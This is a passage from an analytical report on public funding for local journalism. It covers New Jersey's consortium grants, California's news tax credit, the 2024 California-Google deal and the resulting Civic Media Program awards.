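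Free Press Action now wants a dedicated source of funding for the consortium, as does the consortium itself. A trust fund could provide one, but the consortium's history shows that legislators can redirect a large sum before it reaches its intended recipient.

### What the grants have produced

Most of the July 2026 grants were between $40,000 and $60,000. Recipients included Chalkbeat Newark, which covers schools; Central Desi, which reports for South Asian communities; and The Jersey Bee, which publishes in several languages in Essex County. Another grantee, NJ State House News Service, covers state government for outlets that can't send a reporter to Trenton, the capital. Its editor, Deborah Howlett, told Karr that the service wouldn't exist without the consortium.

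By July 2026 the consortium had funded 81 organizations in 19 of the state's 21 counties, according to its *Statement on FY27 State budget funding* (2026). It estimated that its network reached one in four households and said that, as a result, local news sites received more than 18 million visits a year. Pressing Issues says the grants had also funded 220 journalism jobs.

The count of 220 jobs probably includes part-time jobs and some that have ended. The consortium says New Jersey has 5.1 local journalists per 100,000 residents, or about 480 in all. If the 220 jobs were all full-time and existed at once, the consortium would be supporting nearly half of the state's local journalists on a few million dollars a year.

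None of these figures shows whether the grants led residents to know more about their towns or vote more often. To find out, researchers would have to compare places where grantees work with similar places where they don't. The consortium's polls mostly measure demand for local news. In April 2026, 65 percent of New Jersey residents wanted more of it, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. A June poll found voters split on whether local coverage had grown or shrunk over the past five years, roughly as long as the consortium had been making grants. The consortium's budget may be too small for most voters to notice any effect.

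### State money and press independence

The most serious objection to public grants is that newsrooms may go easy on the politicians who pay for them. New Jersey's rules forbid funders from dictating stories, but they can't stop an editor from worrying about next year's budget. On June 10, 2026, Howlett joined Karr and other grantees in Trenton to lobby legislators for the consortium's money, and her news service covers those same legislators. That doesn't show that the service softened its reporting, but it gives readers reason to ask whether it did.

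The record suggests that the cuts came from tight budgets, not retaliation. Still, a legislature angry about a grantee's reporting could cut the consortium's money in the same way, whatever the terms of the grant agreements.

Murphy's signing statement gave critics another reason for suspicion by presenting the consortium as a way to fight false information that "contributed to getting President Trump elected". The law has no such partisan purpose, and it gives the minority party's leaders a say in the board. But a Republican who read the statement could fairly doubt that the grants would be neutral.

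The United States has long subsidized newspapers. The Assembly committee's analysis cites the Post Office Act of 1792, which let newspapers be mailed at very low rates. In the following century, newspapers often made up more than 95 percent of the mail's weight but never more than 15 percent of postal revenue. This is good evidence that the press can stay free while receiving a large subsidy. It is weaker evidence for New Jersey's method, because low postal rates don't require a board to choose among newspapers. A tax credit with fixed rules is closer to the postal subsidy.

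### California's advertising tax bill

In 2024, Senator Steve Glazer introduced SB 1327, which came closer to what Free Press wanted than AB 886 did. Glazer's bill would have taxed the largest platforms' advertising revenue, raising an estimated $500 million a year. Most of the money would have funded a tax credit covering part of journalists' wages. Some would have gone to the California Local News Fellowship, a UC Berkeley program that pays reporters to work in local newsrooms.

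Free Press called SB 1327 "undoubtedly the stronger of the two local-news bills" because it taxed the platforms directly and could lead outlets to hire. But Free Press objected that the bill put no limit on what wealthy broadcasters and large media companies could collect, and did too little for nonprofit and ethnic outlets. Like Free Press's own plan, the bill drew its money from advertising, but it would have distributed that money to employers according to their payrolls rather than their communities' needs.

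The bill needed a two-thirds majority because it proposed a new tax. It passed the Senate by that margin, but lawmakers shelved it that August as part of the state's deal with Google.

### The 2026 tax credit

California adopted a smaller credit on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2222. Assemblymember Chris Ward authored the bill, and Rebuild Local News sponsored it. The credit runs for tax years 2027 through 2031 and is refundable, so a nonprofit or loss-making outlet gets cash if the credit exceeds its tax bill. The first payments will probably arrive in 2028.

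The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2222* (2026) reproduces, gives an outlet $20,000 for each of its first five continuing full-time journalists, $15,000 for each one after that and $7,500 for each part-time journalist, not counting freelancers. The outlet gets an extra $15,000 for each new full-time position.

A newsroom with three continuing full-time journalists would therefore get $60,000, or $20,000 per journalist. A newsroom of 100 would get $100,000 for the first five and $1,425,000 for the other 95, for a total of $1,525,000, or $15,250 per journalist. The higher rate for the first five helps small outlets a little, but the large newsroom still gets about 25 times as much, and there is no cap.

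The value of a new hire is less clear. In *California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), Rebuild Local News says that a newsroom of three that added a fourth journalist in 2027 would earn $95,000, counting both the $20,000 credit and the $15,000 bonus for the new position. But the California Franchise Tax Board, the state tax agency, says in its analysis, *Local News Outlet Refundable Tax Credit*, that a continuing journalist must also have worked full-time for the outlet in the previous year. On that reading, someone new to the outlet would bring only the bonus in the first year, and the newsroom would earn $75,000.

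The tax board expects the credit to cost about $40 million in 2027, less than a tenth of what SB 1327 would have raised annually. It estimates that about 2,600 journalists work for some 600 local news organizations in California, or roughly four at each. The law funds the credit by limiting the deductions that public companies can take for executive pay above $1 million, rather than through a special tax on the platforms. That limit should bring in about $57 million in 2027.

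California's *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026) opposed the bill, mainly because it would pay outlets for journalists they already employed. An outlet that had just cut its staff from six journalists to four would still get a credit for the four. The department also objected to the open-ended cost. Supporters can answer that the credit is meant to prevent layoffs as well as encourage hiring, and that $20,000 is more than half of the lowest qualifying full-time salary, $35,000. The law requires the state to report how many outlets claim the credit and how much they receive, but not how many jobs it saves, so the reports won't settle the argument.

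The bill united groups that had disagreed about making platforms pay for links. The News/Media Alliance, LION Publishers and Public Knowledge signed a letter supporting it (Rebuild Local News, *Historic Local News Coalition of National, State Organizations Urge Gov. Newsom*, 2026), but Free Press Action did not.

### Grants by need or credits by headcount

The credit gives newsrooms more security than New Jersey's grants do. The Assembly committee notes that repealing a tax credit early takes a two-thirds vote, while a legislature can cut a grant program in any budget. The credit also leaves less room for political favoritism. *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism* (2026), the governor's announcement, contrasted the law with President Trump's treatment of the press, much as Murphy had invoked Trump in connection with the New Jersey law. But outlets qualify for the credit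 by meeting fixed tests, such as disclosing their owners, publishing a corrections policy and carrying liability insurance, and no California official will judge their work.

Grants work better where there is no newsroom to subsidize. The coalition's letter describes two California counties, Alpine and Sutter, as news deserts. If someone formed a company in March 2027 to cover one of them, the first tax year it could claim for would be 2029, because a company must have existed for 12 months before the tax year starts. The money would probably come in 2030, and until then the founder would have to pay the reporters from other sources. A body like New Jersey's could give the company a grant in its first year, if the body had the money and the company found a university partner.

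## What did Free Press object to in California's 2024 deal with Google, and what came of the deal?

In August 2024, California lawmakers dropped AB 886 and SB 1327 in exchange for Google's promise to help pay for local news and for an artificial-intelligence program. Free Press Action objected to the secret talks, the small sum, the short time span, the weak support for ethnic and community outlets, and the AI program. The state and Google later cut their first-year payments to $10 million each. In November 2026, California announced the first grants, worth $18.75 million, under a formula that favors small newsrooms much more than AB 886 would have.

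### How the deal replaced the bills

Google fought both bills with lobbying and threats. Over 18 months it spent more than $2.1 million lobbying lawmakers on these and other bills, more than triple its spending in the same period two years earlier, according to The Markup's *California Tried To Make Google Pay News Outlets* (2024). A later article, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom plans no new local journalism funding*, puts the figure at $11 million, which may include spending Google reported after the deal.

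Google temporarily removed links to California news sites, which it called a test of how AB 886 would affect its product. In response to SB 1327, it said it might stop funding nonprofit newsrooms across the country. Mike McGuire, the Democratic leader of the state Senate, called the threats "an abuse of power".

Governor Gavin Newsom had promised not to raise taxes that year, and some supporters of the deal doubted he would sign AB 886, which opponents could portray as a tax. Free Press said Newsom had indicated he would veto either bill. It also listed his office among the negotiators, along with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, Google and the state's largest publishers. Newsom's spokesperson denied that the governor was involved or had taken a position. The next day, Newsom praised the deal for raising money without new taxes.

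Publishers had their own reasons to settle. A deal would bring money sooner, and Google was threatening to stop linking to their sites if AB 886 passed.

### What Google and the state promised

The main new program was a News Transformation Fund, which UC Berkeley's journalism school would run. It would pay outlets mostly according to how many journalists they employed. The table gives the deal's value over five years, assuming Google paid for the AI accelerator throughout.

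| Part of the deal | Paid by | Five-year total | New money for newsrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News fund | Google | $55 million | $55 million |
| News fund | State | $70 million | $70 million |
| Existing grants to newsrooms | Google | $50 million | None |
| AI accelerator | Google | $62.5 million | None promised |
| Total | | $237.5 million | $125 million |

The announced $175 million for journalism included $50 million for grants that Google was already making. The other $125 million was new money, or $25 million a year, and taxpayers would provide more than half of it. Google would spend more on the AI program than on the new fund. The Markup reported that Google had agreed to pay $172 million in all, but the parts it listed add up to $167.5 million.

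The state's share was uncertain from the start because the legislature and governor had to approve the money each year and had not said where it would come from.

### Secrecy and money

Free Press argued that community publishers, working journalists and residents had almost no chance to comment on the deal. "Good policy is made out in the open," Jessica González, Free Press Action's co-chief executive, said in a statement quoted in *California-Google Deal Called 'Disaster for Journalism and Good Government'*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Seven union leaders also called the deal "undemocratic and secretive", and the president of the Society of Professional Journalists said journalists appeared to have lost their place in the discussions. Legislators had held public hearings on the two bills, but the public learned the terms of the deal only after the negotiators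 had finished.

González also called the funding "far too meager". Free Press compared it with Canada, where it said Google had agreed to pay $75 million a year for local news. The Markup cites a Canadian government estimate of $73 million. Google's payments to the California fund would average $11 million a year. With about 41 million people in Canada and 39 million in California, that comes to roughly $1.80 per Canadian and 28 cents per Californian. Counting Google's existing grants would raise the California figure to 54 cents, and adding the AI program would bring it to 86 cents, still less than half the Canadian amount.

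The comparison with Canada supports Free Press's complaint, but it is awkward for the group because Canada got its money through a bargaining code, the approach Free Press opposed, and lost news on Facebook and Instagram in the process. Supporters of California's deal also said the Canadian money had been slow to reach newsrooms.

Comparing the deal with SB 1327 fits Free Press's views better. The bill's 7.25 percent tax was expected to raise $500 million a year, 20 times the new money in the deal. But the bill had not passed the Assembly, and Newsom might have vetoed it.

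The promised money would last only five years, which González called "far too short". A newsroom that used the money to hire a reporter could not count on being able to pay that reporter afterward.

### Ethnic media and the AI program

Free Press said the deal contained no clear, explicit benefits for the outlets that serve many of the more than 40 percent of Californians who speak a language other than English at home. The Markup reported that the fund would reserve some money for smaller or ethnic outlets, but it gave no amount. Free Press was still right that these outlets had no firm guarantee.

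Free Press said no organization representing journalists had asked for the AI accelerator, and that AI should not be a core part of a deal meant to help journalism. Wicks's office said the program would help businesses, nonprofits and researchers experiment with AI on problems such as environmental harm and racial inequity. It would also produce tools to help journalists find and analyze public information. OpenAI was to contribute technical services. The California News Publishers Association backed the deal but wanted more details and a larger share of the program's resources for publishers.

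The Media Guild of the West feared that the program would eliminate more reporting jobs. The announced terms were too vague to show whether it would. A tool that searches public records could give reporters time for more stories or let owners employ fewer reporters.

### The case for taking the money

Google said the agreement continued its work with local news in its home state. Wicks called it "a cross-sector commitment to supporting a free and vibrant press" and said it was just the beginning. Julie Makinen, who chaired the publishers' association, admitted the deal was not what publishers had hoped for. She called it a first step and said political realities had limited what they could get.

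Chris Krewson, who led LION Publishers, doubted that the industry was in a position to turn down any help, pointing to the small Canadian outlets that lost readers and advertising when Facebook dropped news. LION took money from Google and Meta, but its members did depend on traffic that Google could cut off. The deal protected that traffic and promised some money soon, though over the next two years that promise proved not very secure.

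### Cuts and delays

In May 2025, facing a $12 billion budget deficit, Newsom proposed cutting the state's first-year payment from $30 million to $10 million. A week later, Google cut its own from $15 million to $10 million, according to LAist's *Google follows Newsom in reducing support for California local news*. Google could not have made that choice under a tax like SB 1327's. The two cuts reduced the first-year total from $45 million to $20 million.

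After UC Berkeley withdrew, the State Library was to run the fund. Then, days before the 2025 legislative session ended, lawmakers moved it to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz). Bloomberg Government's *California Approves $10 Million for Google News Partnership* (2025) reported that legislators approved the state's $10 million on September 13, in a bill that created the California Civic Media Program and gave GO-Biz discretion over the spending.

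Newsom's January 2026 budget proposal contained no new money for the program. But by July, he and the legislature had agreed on $20 million for two more years, which Google would match, according to his office's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026). *We Actually Have Some Good News for California Media*, from American Community Media, a network of ethnic news outlets, puts the total at $40 million for 2027 and 2028.

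If California and Google both pay in full, each will have contributed $30 million by the end of 2028. That would be 43 percent of the state's original pledge and 55 percent of Google's, with less than a year left in the original five-year period.

### What happened to the AI accelerator?

It is unclear whether Google ever paid for the accelerator or whether anyone built it. GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program*, the program's official page, describes Google's contribution to newsroom grants, but neither that page nor the governor's July 2026 announcement mentions an accelerator. The project may still have gone ahead, because it was meant to serve businesses and researchers as well as journalists, and Google could have funded it separately.

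### How the grant formula works

In April 2026, the program's nine-member advisory board considered two ways of dividing the money. One would pay outlets by headcount, with priority for certain applicants. The other would fund individual proposals and drew on the example of New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium. Several members wanted a mixture, and GO-Biz proposed one in May, according to its *Public Notice of the California Civic Media Program Advisory Board* (2026).

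Most of the money, $16.25 million, would go to outlets based on how many journalists they employ. An outlet would get $20,000 for each of its first five full-time journalists and $10,000 for each one after that, up to a limit of $250,000, reached at 20 journalists. Two part-time journalists would count as one full-time, and freelancers would not count.

The other $2.5 million, about 13 percent of the total, would form a needs-based pool. An outlet could seek up to twice its headcount award from this pool, but the two awards together could not exceed $250,000. Outlets with no employed journalists could get up to $40,000. An independent committee would score the applications, using local economic data and short answers about the outlet's plans, future and service to disadvantaged communities. Grants would go to the highest scorers first, until the money ran out, with at least $250,000 initially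 reserved for each of 13 regions.

The limit makes a large difference. If California has about 2,600 journalists, as the state tax board estimates, dividing the $18.75 million equally among them would provide about $7,200 each. A newsroom with 100 journalists would get $720,000, and one with five would get $36,000. Under GO-Biz's formula, the large newsroom gets no more than $250,000 and the small one gets $100,000 before any needs-based money.

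Large publishers objected to the cap. Jeff Glasser, the Los Angeles Times's general counsel and a board member, said it penalized the newsrooms that had hired the most journalists and been hurt most by digital advertising. A column on ArcaMax, a news and features site, gave the News/Media Alliance's view that the cap was "counterproductive and likely illegal" because the law required payment by headcount. That legal argument looks doubtful if GO-Biz has the discretion Bloomberg Government describes, and the formula still counts journalists, up to 20. By contrast, Latino Times' *Why California’s Media Coalition Must Stand United for the Civic Media Program* argued that paying purely by headcount would favor corporate and legacy media.

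The May guidelines also excluded broadcasters, which ruled out the television companies that had worried Free Press Action but also community radio. Radio Bilingüe, which broadcasts to Latino communities, had asked the board to include stations serving rural listeners, people who don't speak English and people who read little.

### Free Press's warning and its later welcome

In September 2025, Free Press Action was wary of the new program. In Free Press' *Better Guardrails and More Funding Are Needed for California's Civic Media Program* (2025), Mike Rispoli said the program needed strong protection against political interference because GO-Biz was closely tied to the governor. He recommended New Jersey's system as a model. He also called the state's $10 million "far too little" and said California should treat it as a down payment.

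GO-Biz dealt with part of the first concern. In February 2026 it named the advisory board and an outside administrator, according to *California Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development Announces Civic Media Program* (2026). The administrator, the James B. McClatchy Foundation, ran the applications with Journalism Funding Partners, a nonprofit that Google chose to handle its share of the money. The May guidelines barred GO-Biz and the board from the committee that scored applicants. But GO-Biz still drafts the rules, and the governor and legislature still control the state's money.

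By June 2026, Free Press Action was much more positive. In Free Press' *California's Civic Media Program Marks Significant Progress Over Past Efforts* (2026), its journalism advocacy director, Alex Frandsen, called the program "a meaningful step forward" and said officials had resisted significant pressure from powerful media interests. The first round was no larger than in September, so the change of tone mainly reflected the program's design. Some evidence suggests that officials listened to small publishers. The draft rules required outlets to have held media liability insurance for a year, and in April Julian Do of American Community Media warned that many ethnic outlets had none. The May version required the insurance only when an outlet received its award.

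The group still thought the needs-based pool was too small and tied too closely to the size of a newsroom. Under the formula, an outlet with one full-time journalist could get no more than $40,000 from the pool, however great its community's need. One with ten journalists could receive $150,000 for its headcount and another $100,000 from the pool. The May guidelines also required three years of operation, which excluded new outlets even in towns that had no other. Free Press Action wanted the program to pay for new kinds of local news as well as existing newsrooms, but it won little on that point.

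### The first awards

On November 23, 2026, Newsom celebrated $18.75 million in awards to 214 news organizations, an average of about $88,000 each. More than 60 percent had fewer than ten employees, and nearly 30 percent belonged to an ethnic media network, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). Recipients report in more than 20 languages, and every region received at least $415,000. The Korea Daily, which serves Korean Americans, was among those selected (Song, *California Civic Media Program*, 2026).

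These figures count recipients, not dollars, and the state had not yet published the individual amounts. Large newsrooms could have received most of the money despite being a minority of recipients. For example, if the 85 largest recipients averaged $150,000, they would have received 68 percent of the total, leaving an average of about $46,500 for the other 129.

It is also unclear how much went to newspapers owned by hedge funds. Greg Little of the Mariposa Gazette had urged the board to exclude these papers, but the May guidelines did not, though they disqualified outlets controlled by lobbying firms and political committees. The $250,000 cap limits what a single large newsroom can collect, but a chain could receive more if the program treats its papers as separate organizations. According to *California invests in local news* (Peck, 2026), Newsom has since called for changes to the new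 journalism tax credit to keep it from subsidizing hedge funds.

The state plans to publish the amounts after it completes the grant agreements, and a full report on the first round should follow at the end of 2027. GO-Biz is revising the rules for a second round, which it expects to open in summer 2027. California also plans two new $3 million grant programs that year, one for ethnic media and one for public media.
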